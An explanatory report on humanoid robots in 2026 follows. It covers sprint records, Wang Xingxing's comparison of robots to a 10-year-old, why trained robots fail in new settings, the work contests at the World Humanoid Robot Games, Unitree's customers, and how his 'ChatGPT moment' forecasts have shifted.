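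The sports scientists were not impressed by a sprint that ends in a crash. Matt Bundle of the University of Montana told AsiaOne that a good top speed is no use to a runner who ends up "in a heap of broken bones". Jamkrajang said she would be more impressed by robots that could turn better and make their own decisions, such as noticing an obstacle and slowing to avoid it, but "we haven't seen this yet".

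She is right about sprint speeds, though robots have handled bends and obstacles separately. Tiangong Ultra ran the bends when it won the 400 metres, and the small G1 dodged obstacles at around 2 metres per second in the Caltech experiments. Avoiding an obstacle while running at 12 metres per second is far harder. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second every second, the robot would have to detect the obstacle at least 18 metres away to stop in time.

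## What did Wang mean by comparing robots to a 10-year-old?

When Wang Xingxing compared robotics to a 10-year-old child in February 2026, he was most likely describing how mature the technology was rather than how clever robots were, because in the same statement he estimated how long robots would take to come into wide use. But in the English versions, which are short translations, he doesn't specify which of a child's abilities he had in mind.

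### The remark and its translations

*The Level of Development of Humanoid Robots Assessed* (2026), from the Latvian news site BB.LV, has the longest quotation: "Currently, robotics is at the level of a ten-year-old child." Wang added that breakthroughs came every year, but that widespread use was at least three to five years away and no more than ten. The site misspells his name, so his words may have been translated into another language before English.

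TechNode also reports Wang talking about robotics technology in general, and lists three obstacles he named: robots' AI had a limited ability to generalise, too many mass-produced core components were faulty, and robots lacked standardised jobs to do. The last two are problems of a young industry and have nothing to do with a child's mind, which is the best evidence that Wang meant the maturity of the whole field.

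He might still have meant intelligence, since TechNode puts generalisation first. Physical ability is the least likely reading, because on 17 February, less than a week before BB.LV published the remark, Unitree's humanoids performed a martial arts routine that few 10-year-olds could match. The question can't be settled without a full record of what he said in Chinese.

The performance may explain why he chose such a modest comparison. Viewers of the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show, had just seen robots doing kung fu. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* points out that a stage helps a robot a great deal, because the floor is flat and grippy, the lighting is fixed in advance, and the robot performs a prepared routine in time with the music. Liu (2026), in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?*, credits the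 robots with a real advance in stability but cautions that a stage is a controlled environment.

### A later version that may not be his

A more specific comparison appeared in August. *宇树王兴兴被问360多个问题* (新机测评社, 2026) reports that Wang told investors Unitree's humanoids had bodies that surpassed an adult's and the brain of a child aged 5 to 8. If he did, he was clearly talking about intelligence by then.

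There are good reasons to doubt it. The article ends with a notice that AI generated it. It describes the online session of 7 August at which Unitree's managers answered investors' questions before the share sale. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026), a financial newspaper's report on the same session, quotes Wang at length but includes no comparison to a child. The managers replied in writing, and Wang's quoted answer about the robots' "brain" is dry. He said Unitree was training its models on large amounts of data from real robots so that they could follow instructions in ordinary language.

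Zheng could not have quoted every answer, so the omission alone proves little. But the AI-written article also has mistakes. It puts the robots at the level of a 5- to 8-year-old and, in the same sentence, at preschool level, although Chinese children usually start school at six. It values Unitree at about 42 billion yuan, but the share price it gives implies about 61 billion. Unless a better source turns up, the August version is not reliable enough to quote as Wang's words.

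Another comparison, from July, has somewhat better support. 中华网's *王兴兴：5到10年机器人走进家庭 从“能动”到“能想”的挑战* (2026), a reposted blog article about his interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that Wang called today's robots 高学历低能儿, roughly a child with excellent qualifications who can't cope with practical life. He was describing the robots' poor generalisation, so the phrase is more informative than an age.

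### Why a trained robot fails in a new room

At Yabuli in March, Wang gave a more technical account of what was holding robots back. CnTechPost lists three bottlenecks: AI models generalise too weakly, good training data is scarce, and reinforcement learning does not yet improve enough with scale.

The year before, Wang had given an example of the generalisation he wanted (Liu and Qiao, 2025, *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*). If its owner asks, a humanoid should be able to hand a bottle of water to a particular person in a large group, in a place it has never been. The robot has to find the bottle, pick out the right person, get past chairs, hold the bottle firmly without crushing it and let go at the right moment. A 10-year-old would do this without practice.

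Part of the difficulty is accuracy. In August, Wang said that robot models could carry out a movement more or less correctly but ended up a few millimetres or centimetres off, as Wu reported. Angles show how easily this happens. If a robot's arm is 60 centimetres long and its shoulder joint is wrong by one degree, the hand misses by

60 cm × tan 1° ≈ 1 cm

An error of that size matters a great deal when the robot handles toy bricks, whose studs are 8 millimetres apart, but hardly at all when it picks up a cushion. A sprinting robot's foot can also land a centimetre out of place without much harm, and the policy can correct the error in the next step.

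Wang contrasted robots with language models, whose inputs and outputs are digital, so almost nothing gets lost on the way in or out. A robot's camera and joint sensors give slightly wrong readings, its motors don't do exactly what the software commands, and the errors build up each time the robot senses and moves. In an example from Wang, reported in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来* (高, 2026), the camera images show the hand about to grasp an object, but the grasp fails in the last few millimetres.

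The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. If a robot completes each step with probability p and can't try again after a failure, its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ, assuming the steps fail independently.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

This may be why the drop Wang describes is so sharp. Suppose an unfamiliar kitchen lowers a robot's success rate at each step from 99 to 95 per cent. The robot still looks competent at any one moment, but its success rate on a 20-step job falls from 82 to 36 per cent.

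Children make mistakes too, but they notice when a cup slips and grab it again. A robot that could retry each failed step once, with the same 95 per cent chance of success, would complete the 20-step job 95 per cent of the time. Noticing and correcting mistakes may therefore help more than making slightly fewer of them. Wang considers today's large models weak at this, particularly when a robot is touching an object.

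### Why data is scarce

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written. Nobody has a comparable amount of data on robot movements, and collecting it is slow and expensive because a real machine has to make each movement in real time.

Videos of people doing housework are plentiful, but they lack the movement data a robot needs. Wang He, the founder of the robot maker Galbot, explained the problem in a speech at the World Robot Conference in August, China Electronics News reported. Vision-language-action models, a common kind of robot model, turn camera images and an instruction into movements, and they can learn only from recordings that include movement data. World models, which learn to predict what will happen next, can learn from ordinary video, but video doesn't show how many degrees each robot joint should turn. Galbot and others are trying to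 combine the two kinds of model. Unitree is working on both, according to Zheng.

Wang Xingxing planned to address the shortage by having robots collect data while they work, as he announced at Yabuli. If 10,000 humanoids worked 10 hours a day, they would record 100,000 hours of experience daily. That is about twice as many hours as a 10-year-old has been awake, which is about 50,000.

The child therefore learns far more from each hour. The comparison isn't completely fair, because evolution has given children a head start and adults explain things to them, but it suggests that more data is only part of the answer. Wang himself argued in August 2025 that the industry was paying too much attention to data and too little to models, according to Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*. That is compatible with data being scarce, because a better model would need less of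 it than current models do. According to 中华网, the two ways forward are for robots to collect their own data or to run on models that need little of it.

### Trial and error, one task at a time

CnTechPost doesn't explain what Wang meant by the third bottleneck, the poor "scale effect" of reinforcement learning. He probably meant that practicing one task does little to help a robot with the next. Engineers can make a robot better at running with more simulated practice, but this won't teach it to fold a shirt.

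Running also suits the method unusually well. The simulator needs to model little more than the robot's body and a hard floor, and the reward can be based on the robot's speed. To practise laundry, the robot would need a simulator that handles soft cloth realistically and a formula that scores how well it has folded a shirt. Engineers would have to write another formula for washing up.

Reinforcement learning can work very well on real robots for a single task. At the August conference, Gao Jiyang, chief executive of the robot company Galaxea, said that several dozen machines practising together could refine movements from centimetre to millimetre accuracy and raise the success rate to 99.9 per cent. He also said that one long task needed about 10 hours of further training. At that rate, a hundred household tasks would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break. Gao hoped to cut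 the time per task to one hour in 2027.

Wang had the same complaint about Unitree's own robots. According to Gao, Wang said they could do some simple assembly, but more slowly than people, and that they needed retraining for each new task.

Wang proposes to solve this by automating the engineers' work as well. In the system he described in August, general AI models search research papers and open-source projects, write control code for a robot and test it in a simulator. The code then runs on a real robot, AI models and people score the result, and the scores go back to the model that writes the code. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) describes this as a way to shorten development. It could greatly reduce the work needed to teach each new skill, but it would not by itself make a robot better at handling an unfamiliar cup.

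By November the system was still mostly a plan. According to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Wang said that large AI models could already collect and label data, train themselves and measure their own progress with little human help, but that robotics, including at Unitree, was moving more slowly. In the same speech he announced that two Unitree robots could now fight each other without human control. A single model processes the camera images and chooses among a dozen to 20 moves. An opponent is less predictable than a running lane, so this is some progress towards handling change, though the robot still chooses from moves it has already learned.

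### How large is the drop?

Wang did not say how far a robot's success rate falls from nearly 100 per cent when its surroundings change. A fall to either 80 or 20 per cent would count as a sharp drop, but the robot could be useful at home only in the first case.

The other founders' speeches clarify the comparison a little. Gao said that robots worked at about 70 to 80 per cent of human speed and could reliably manage tasks that needed centimetre accuracy, but not yet millimetre accuracy. Wang He defined a breakthrough as a robot succeeding 70 to 80 per cent of the time, without special training, at tasks that people can also do without special training. He expected the industry to get there in the future, so he must think that today's robots do worse. A 10-year-old would succeed at nearly all such tasks. However, all three founders sell robots, and none described the tests behind his figures.

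The simulated Noetix robot similarly coped much worse with shoves when running at speeds above its training range. But any shove is harder to withstand at higher speeds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

A test of household skills could measure how well a robot handles unfamiliar conditions by changing one thing at a time. The robot would first do a task in its training room with the objects it had practised on. It would then repeat the task with a new object in the same room, with the old object in a new room, and with the old object and room but a reworded instruction. Each change can cause a different failure. A robot may misjudge its grip on an unfamiliar mug, lose its way in an unfamiliar kitchen, or fetch the wrong thing because someone asked for "something to drink out of". Giving a few 10-year-olds the same tasks would let researchers check Wang's comparison.

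Such a test also needs many attempts. A robot that succeeds only 74 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Even 30 successes out of 30 could come from a robot that succeeds only about 90 per cent of the time. A short video of a robot making a bed is therefore very weak evidence of how reliably it makes beds.

### Clever models in clumsy bodies

General AI models already reason far better than a 10-year-old, and engineers can connect one to a robot. At a meeting for Unitree's partners in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026, Wang showed tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 ran on the small G1 humanoid. 中华网 reported that the robot washed its brushes while painting, played Chinese chess and the board game gomoku, and found its own way around unfamiliar rooms. Wang said that his team had given the model only written prompts, without extra training or complicated programming.

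This is strong evidence against the idea that robots are held back by childlike intelligence. A model that OpenAI had not trained for the G1 found the way through an unfamiliar room, which is a form of generalisation. Wang concluded that GPT-6 had solved some of the planning and navigation that robots need. The remaining problem was physical contact. Picking up a small object was fairly easy, but assembling precise parts was still hard.

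The division of labour explains why. To tidy a desk, a general model can take a second or two to work out that the pens belong in the cup and the cup belongs on the shelf. Closing the fingers around a pen requires corrections many times a second, based on how the pen moves and how hard the fingers press. Text contains very little information about this, so training on millions of books gives a model almost no practice at it.

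Roboticists have known about this imbalance for decades and call it Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier for computers to match adults at intelligence tests or board games than to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The robot sprinters of 2026 have overturned part of the paradox by running faster than any person, but it still largely holds for tasks that require hands.

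### Is one age a fair summary?

The comparison has some merit as a quick guide for the public. A healthy 10-year-old runs, jumps and follows instructions, and can look very capable, but couldn't be relied on to run a production line. Wang took a similar view of his own products in August, when he said Unitree had held back from large-scale deployment because robots weren't yet efficient or versatile enough to compete with people. A child also improves every year, which fits what he said about steady breakthroughs.

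Comparing a robot to a 10-year-old is misleading because people use age to predict one ability from another, which doesn't work for robots. Someone who knows that a child is 10 can guess fairly well how fast she runs, whether she can pour a drink and what she'll do if she spills it.

| Ability | Humanoid robots in 2026 | A typical 10-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Running 100 metres | 8.64 seconds, faster than any person | Much slower than an adult sprinter |
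| Planning a task | Better than a child, with a general AI model | Good, with some reminders |
| Finding the way around a strange room | Possible in Unitree's tests with GPT-6 | Easy |
| Repeating a practised task in the same place | Nearly 100 per cent success, according to Wang | Nearly always successful, if willing |
| Repeating it with a different object | Success drops sharply | Little or no difference |
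| Learning a long new task | About 10 hours of further training, according to Gao | Often a single demonstration |
| Fitting small parts together | Difficult, with errors of millimetres or more | Builds detailed models from toy bricks |

A robot does better than an adult in some rows and may do worse than a toddler in others. By their first birthday, most children can pick up a raisin between finger and thumb from any table in any room. Averaging these abilities into an age of 10 hides the differences between them, which a buyer would most need to know.

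It could also be dangerous. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Wang expects that within ten years every household may have a small robot that does the laundry, grills a steak and provides basic care when someone is ill. Many parents would let a 10-year-old carry a bowl of hot soup to a sick grandparent. A humanoid that had never handled that bowl might plan the trip perfectly but drop the soup.

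## Does a faster robot make a more useful one?

A faster robot is more useful for jobs that consist mainly of getting somewhere, such as inspecting a pipeline or reaching an emergency. Most other work depends more on recognising and handling objects, and a 100-metre sprint tests neither. The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games also had 21 contests modelled on real jobs. In one of them, a firefighting exercise on 16 August, only 3 of the 12 teams that took part finished.

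### The case for speed

Zhou Di, a senior engineer at China's science ministry, defended robot sprinting when Unitree unveiled its Superman prototype in August. He told Yicai that the aim was better balance, quicker reactions and the ability to handle difficult ground, rather than speed itself. In his view, robots need the same control technology to cross obstacles in a factory, climb stairs or move through rough terrain in an emergency.

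The argument is sound for the motors. By the earlier rough estimate, Tiangong Ultra's knee must supply about 216 newton-metres on average while a foot is on the ground in a sprint. To climb a stair, one leg must lift the robot's weight, about 540 newtons. Even if the knee bends so far that this force passes 30 centimetres from the joint, the motor must supply only about 160 newton-metres. The robot could carry 20 kilograms upstairs with roughly the torque it uses to sprint.

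A sprinting robot also has to correct its balance quickly. At six steps a second, it has about a sixth of a second to correct a stumble before the next foot lands, so sensors and motors that are quick enough for a sprint are more than quick enough for walking.

Cooling is a weaker reason to think a faster robot is more useful. Xu Qiaosheng, a robotics investor who watched the Games, said the tougher competition placed heavy demands on batteries and cooling, according to CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). But a half marathon tests cooling far better than a nine-second race does, and its demands are closer to those of a full shift of work.

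In its May 2026 prospectus, Wang's company, Unitree, divided a robot's software into a "cerebellum", which controls the body, and a "brain", which interprets the surroundings and decides what to do. The company called skilled whole-body movement an important foundation for complex tasks, but said robots would also need the brain before they could be widely used in factories, services and homes.

Unitree's spending followed the same order. The company concentrated first on bodies and movement, and began to increase its research on its robots' brains in 2024. It then planned to put 2.02 billion of the 4.2 billion yuan it sought from its share sale into AI models, and 1.11 billion into robot bodies.

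Unitree's robot dogs are a useful precedent. The company claimed speed records for two of them, the A1 in 2020 at 3.3 metres per second and the Go1 in 2021 at 4.7. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026) reports that robot dogs now inspect power grids, subway tunnels and gas pipelines. They don't need hands for this work because it mostly involves reaching a place and recording what is there. But inspection depends more on walking reliably over bad ground than on running fast, so the precedent supports making robots better walkers rather than pursuing speed records.

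### The case against

Sprinting in a lane avoids most of the difficulties of practical work. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that the real measure of progress would be whether humanoids in warehouses and factories "work autonomously for hours and generate real economic value". Popa (2026) reported in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that roboticists considered running fast on a known course far easier for a machine than folding laundry.

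Some people who sell robots agree. Yu Chao, chief executive of Lumos Robotics, told CP24 that the Games could improve hardware and promote the industry, but that "simply running and jumping does not improve efficiency". Hua Rong of the robot maker Zeroth said the real competition would be over whether a robot solved its buyer's problems after the sale. Both have a commercial reason to steer attention towards products, but the event also advertises their industry, so they have little reason to belittle it.

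The dispute had already begun in April, after Unitree's H1 reached 10 metres per second. Zheng Lei, chief economist at the financial technology company Samoyed Cloud, called the speed an important first step, Hu reported. Zheng said practical use would also require robots to avoid obstacles in real time and coordinate several tasks. Precise work with the hands, such as picking up pieces of broken glass, remained a major limitation, he said.

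Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that people see a robot do one thing well and wrongly assume it has a person's general competence (Randolph, 2026, *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*). Someone who can run a half marathon can almost certainly open a door, but a robot that can run one may not be able to.

The obstacle race at the Games shows how much a predictable track helps. The Tianjiao team won the flat 400 metres in 38.15 seconds. A day later it won the 400-metre obstacle race in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). The obstacles cut its average speed from about 10.5 to 1.6 metres per second, roughly the pace of a brisk walk.

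Guo, the engineer in charge of Tiangong Ultra, said that the hardest part of the obstacle race was controlling the whole body in response to what the robot perceived. His team had trained its robots on human motion data so they could adjust their posture and recover from disturbances.

The robots may also have had human help over the obstacles. The 100- and 400-metre obstacle races were the only track events that did not require full autonomy, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). The organisers probably did not discount the flat 400-metre time, since every robot in that race had to run without a human operator.

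### How much time would speed save?

Even a robot that could safely run at work would often save little time. If it spends a fraction f of a job travelling, and then travels s times as fast, the share of the total time it saves is

time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

| Share of the job spent travelling | Saved by travelling twice as fast | Saved by travelling ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
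| 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 81% |

A robot that makes beds and restocks towels might spend a tenth of its time moving between rooms. Moving between rooms ten times as fast would save it less than 3 minutes in a 30-minute job. Handling the sheets and towels twice as fast would save 13.5 minutes.

Sprinting speed is also hard to use indoors, because few corridors have the roughly 14 metres of clear space that a sprinting robot needs to stop.

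Emergencies are the best case for speed. A robot takes more than two minutes to reach a fire 200 metres away at 1.5 metres per second, but only about 20 seconds at 10 metres per second. The time saved could matter a great deal if the robot can do something useful when it arrives.

### Moravec's paradox on the running track

Moravec used evolution to explain why a small child's perception and movement are harder to reproduce in a machine than an adult's reasoning. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and still takes effort.

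Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job of laundry, from carrying the basket to folding and ironing. Fung points out that a shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve trapped under another garment. When someone lifts one corner, the rest of the cloth changes shape. People shake the shirt, feel it slip and adjust their grip with hardly a thought.

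The sprint records are a weaker counterexample to Moravec's claim than they seem. He was writing about things that people find easy, and running 100 metres in under 10 seconds is hard for everyone. The everyday skill is moving across uneven or cluttered ground without falling, and the 2026 robots were much less impressive at that.

The evolutionary explanation fits less well than the observation does. Animals were running long before any had hands that could fold cloth. If older skills were always harder to build, engineers should have found running harder than folding cloth.

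How easily engineers can simulate a task and score the result is a better predictor of whether a robot can do it than how fast the robot runs. Running is much easier to simulate and score than laundry.

### What has moved from racing robots to working ones?

Joint technology developed for one kind of robot can be reused in another. According to saranormous's (2026) unofficial English translation of Unitree's March prospectus, the company adapted the motion-control software and components of its robot dogs for its first humanoid, the H1, in 2023. It also used the force control from its robots' joints in PUMP, a home fitness machine with adjustable resistance.

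There is less evidence that racing itself led to better working robots. Han Gang, a motion-control expert at X-Humanoid, told People's Daily that the centre used joints with a torque of 300 newton-metres in 2025 and that stronger ones had since spread through the industry. He said they had made robots faster, but gave no example of a working robot that needed them. Sun (2026) reports in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* that many teams in the firefighting contest used joints from UBTECH, whose range stops at 200 newton-metres. Those joints are weaker than the ones X-Humanoid used a year earlier.

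X-Humanoid also used a different robot from its sprinter for the work events. It entered TianYi 2.0, which has wheels instead of legs and a torso that moves up and down between 130 and 165 centimetres, according to *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026). All four of the centre's robots ran on the same software platform, so the sprinter and the working robot may share some software, but a robot on wheels cannot use a running stride.

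Unitree's fast H1 also became less suited to practical work. It can still be used to test a leg motor, but without its hands it can't do tasks such as plugging in a cable.

Training methods transfer to new tasks better than trained programs do. Tiangong 2.0 Pro learned to carry boxes in much the same way as other robots learn to run. But a program trained for one job may be useless for another. The program Cassie used to run 100 metres, for example, was useless even for standing still.

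Teams in other sports have made similar promises. China Daily's *Robots rapidly adapt to real-world tasks* (2026) reports that Kong Deran, an engineer with the team that won the lightweight tug-of-war, suggested that her robots' hands could soon help with household tasks. Her team had programmed the hands for maximum grip, which suits a rope, but a household robot also has to handle fragile objects such as eggs.

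Tennis is a more convincing case, because the ball rarely comes back the same way twice. Galbot's robot Xingzai played the former professional Zheng Jie at the opening ceremony and chose its own shots, People's Daily reports. It fell over once, got up and continued. Xingzai had to see, decide and recover from a mistake, none of which matters much in a sprint, though the match doesn't show that it would be good at housework.

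No maker seems to have documented a part or program that it developed for the 100 metres and then put into a working robot. But the record times are only a few months old, and companies may not disclose where a component came from.

### The work contests at the Games

The organisers based the work contests on interviews with people in fields such as shops, landscaping and emergency rescue. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) describes a restaurant where a robot had to put a snack in a microwave and set the timer to five minutes. It lost points if the timer was off by more than a minute, or if it spilled too much of a drink.

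The published results are patchy:

| Contest | What the robots had to do | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | Identify two hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire in 30 minutes | 3 of 12 teams finished on 16 August |
| Housework | Tidy a room, fold clothes, wash and hang laundry | 38 teams entered; no success rate |
| Hotel | Move luggage, restock a room and make the bed in 30 minutes | More than 10 teams entered; no success rate |
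| Office | Arrange nameplates, print and shred documents | "Many" did so autonomously |
| Power-tool assembly | Drive screws | The winner drove 18 in five minutes, autonomously |
| Five-part event | Run, carry, pass and grasp objects, go round obstacles | Tiangong Ultra won in 7 minutes 38 seconds, autonomously |

Firefighting is the only event with a clear completion rate, and the sample is small. Only 12 of the 23 entrants competed that day, and a quarter of those finished. The contest was held outdoors at a real fire station, where rain and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise objects. The UniX AI team finished within the time limit, although its robot was slower than a human firefighter and needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher. X-Humanoid's Tiangong team completed one of the three tasks. Its representative, Jin Chenran, said the failures were valuable data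 for improving the software.

The rate for robots working alone could be even lower. Sun saw team members in virtual-reality headsets adjusting their robots remotely shortly before their runs. The same equipment lets an operator see through a robot's cameras and guide its movements during a task.

The rules allowed this in all the work contests but gave a remote-controlled run only half the points. In the housework event, any human intervention halved the score for the entire run. A robot could earn 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for laundry. A robot that tidied and folded perfectly by itself would score 175, while a remote-controlled robot that did all three tasks perfectly would score 150. A team therefore gained from stepping in only if its help more than doubled the robot's points before the penalty.

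The organisers don't seem to have published how many work runs were remote-controlled. CP24 reported that Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, said more than 40 per cent of all 51 events required full autonomy. In the others, a good score could come from a capable robot or a skilled operator.

The housework contest also tested whether a robot could change its plans. During the chores, a voice told it that a parcel had arrived, and it had to stop, bring the parcel inside and return to what it was doing. A score for that task alone would better show how useful a robot is at home than another tenth of a second off the sprint record.

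Robots did better at narrow tasks with specialised hands. LinkerBot's winning entry in power-tool assembly took about 17 seconds per screw. That is slow if the screws were already in place, since a person with an electric screwdriver needs only a few seconds for each, but more respectable if the robot had to pick up and position them. AgiBot's OmniHand won the other seven gold medals for dexterous hands, in events such as picking up beans with tweezers and weighing powder, which need much finer control than running.

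Tiangong Ultra's win in the five-part event is the best evidence that a fast robot can also do useful things. The event combined running with moving heavy objects, passing items along, grasping a target and getting around obstacles, and the same model also won the sprint. Shenzhen News's *百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录* (2026) reports that it won the five-part event by a wide margin, but doesn't give the other teams' times, the weights of the objects or the number of failed attempts. The article's pictures and video came from UBTECH, the largest shareholder in X-Humanoid.

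Running speed probably had little effect on the winning time. Even if the running section was 400 metres long, Tiangong Ultra could have covered it in about 40 seconds at its racing pace, leaving almost seven minutes for everything else.

### Who buys humanoids?

Researchers and schools provided 73.6 per cent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and commercial and consumer buyers provided 17.4 per cent, according to Hernández Dalas (2026) in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* gives the same figure for research and education. That leaves 9 per cent for industry, the third category in Unitree's filings.

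Unitree earned about 595 million yuan from humanoids in those nine months, which gives the amounts below.

| Customers | Share of humanoid revenue | Approximate revenue (million yuan) | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and education | 73.6% | 438 | Experiments and teaching |
| Commercial and consumer | 17.4% | 104 | Shows, shops, tourist sites, companionship |
| Industry | 9.0% | 54 | Reception, guided tours, manufacturing, inspection |

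Even the industrial share comes largely from receiving and guiding visitors to companies rather than from factory work. Live in the Future's *The World's Most Profitable Humanoid Robot Company* (2026) quotes Unitree's disclosure that this work made up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of industrial revenue. The article's headline wrongly attributes 60 per cent of the whole company's revenue to tour guides, when the correct share is about 5 or 6 per cent of humanoid revenue.

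Manufacturing and inspection would then account for only 16 to 27 million yuan. At the average price of 167,600 yuan reported by eWeek, that is about 100 to 160 robots. The estimate is rough because it relies on a second-hand quotation and industrial customers may have bought more expensive models, but it suggests that very few of Unitree's humanoids went to factories.

These sales are more than a year old, and the mix may have changed. Unitree credited part of its growth in early 2026 to a wider range of uses for humanoids. But in May it warned investors that fine handling, decision-making and adaptation to irregular settings were immature, and that battery life and durability had not been tested on a large scale.

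Laboratories need a sturdy, affordable robot to test their software on, so one that runs well without breaking is useful to them. But because Unitree sells to these laboratories, its sales are poor evidence that humanoids can replace workers.

### Factories, shops and warehouses

Unitree tested its own AI model in its factory in early 2026, using it to assemble joint motors autonomously, according to the translated March prospectus. But in May the company described its factory work as a pilot for research and testing. It had not carried out large-scale training in factories by the end of 2025, or put its general robot model into its products at scale.

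Other companies had robots closer to everyday use by August. Galbot said its pharmacy robots were working in nearly 100 shops in more than 10 Chinese cities, Xinhua reported. Galaxea planned to put its robots into unstaffed warehouses and supermarkets during the year, and had an agreement with the online retailer JD.com for sorting and shelving. The Galaxea robot that picked and packed orders at the World Robot Conference ran on wheels, which are simpler than legs on a flat warehouse floor and can't trip.

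None of these companies seems to have published a measured comparison with human workers. The closest is the estimate by Galaxea's Gao Jiyang that robots work at 70 to 80 per cent of human speed.

A proper comparison would count finished work over days or weeks and account for breakdowns, faulty items and the time people spend helping. A robot working at 75 per cent of human speed for 16 hours would do as much as a person does in one and a half eight-hour shifts. But the industry analyst Liu Dingding told Tao that a robot loses its value if someone has to operate it. If the robot in this example needed an operator throughout, two people would each work a full shift to get one and a half shifts of work done.

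## How reliable are Wang's forecasts?

Wang Xingxing has been fairly reliable about what robots would be physically able to do within a few months. His sprint forecast was off by less than two months. He has been much less reliable about when robots will manage most tasks in unfamiliar places, which he calls their "ChatGPT moment". In August 2025 he thought it could be as little as a year away, and in October 2026 he still thought it could be a year away.

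### What would count as a "ChatGPT moment"?

The term "ChatGPT moment" refers to the release of OpenAI's chatbot in late 2022, which abruptly changed what the public thought AI could do. Wang's test for such a moment in robotics is whether robots can complete about 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar settings when given a spoken or written instruction, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

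He reached this wording in stages. In August 2025, his examples, in Geopolitechs' translation, were taking someone a bottle of water and tidying an unfamiliar room. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* reports that in November he asked for about 80 per cent of tasks in an unfamiliar place, with no second percentage. The "double 80 per cent" appears in a December television interview, which 纯钧 (2025) covered in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来*.

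Because of the second percentage, a robot can pass the double test with an overall success rate of only 64 per cent, by completing 80 per cent of its tasks in four homes out of five and none in the fifth. A robot that completes 79 per cent in every home fails, although most buyers would prefer it.

Wang also hasn't said which tasks count. A robot could nearly always succeed at picking up a cup but never at cleaning a kitchen. The test has no speed requirement either, so a robot would pass even if it took an hour to pour a glass of water. It is also unclear whether a kitchen counts as unfamiliar if the robot has never seen it but has trained in thousands like it.

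A fair test would have a time limit, ban extra training and remote control, and let someone other than the maker choose the tasks and places. For example, testers could take one robot to 50 homes, give it 20 tasks in each, for 1,000 attempts in total, and require at least 16 successes in at least 40 homes. A robot with a true success rate of 80 per cent in every home would probably fail, because chance alone would leave it below 16 in more than a third of them. It would need a true rate of about 85 per cent to be more likely than not to pass. No maker seems to have published results from a test like this.

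### How the date has moved

The dates below are Wang's estimates counted from the month he gave them. The February forecast is about widespread use, which could come years after a robot passed the test if the robots were slow or expensive.

| When he spoke | What he forecast | Dates if progress is fast | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One to three years if fast, three to five at most | August 2026 to August 2028 | August 2030 |
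| November 2025 | No date, only that anyone who managed it in 2026 or 2027 would lead the world | None | None |
| December 2025 | One to two years | December 2026 to December 2027 | None |
| February 2026 | Widespread use in three to five years, ten at most | February 2029 to February 2031 | February 2036 |
| March 2026 | At least two to three years | March 2028 to March 2029 | None |
| July 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest | July 2028 to July 2029 | None |
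| August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five or even ten at the slowest | August 2028 to August 2029 | August 2036 |
| October 2026 | Possibly one or two years | October 2027 to October 2028 | None |

News reports of the August 2025 speech seem to contradict one another about timing. Bloomberg's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* gives a range of one to three years, Liu and Qiao give one to five, and the headline of zhangxinyue (2025), *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*, gives three to five. The translated speech contains a fast case and a slow case, and each outlet seems to have reported one or merged the two.

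Over the following year, Wang pushed his earliest date for the "ChatGPT moment" back two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, and his latest date back six. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noticed the change at the time in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*. TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026) reports Wang's July forecast from a forum in Xi'an. It matches the fast case he gave in Beijing four weeks later, so he did not misspeak in August.

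At an industry fair in Shanghai on 12 October, Wang brought the date forward again, saying the turning point would come fairly soon, perhaps even in one or two years (胡, 2026, *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*). He credited OpenAI's GPT-6, which his team had been testing on robots, and thought GPT-7 might solve the problem of embodied intelligence outright in 2027. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade or more was not believing in AI enough.

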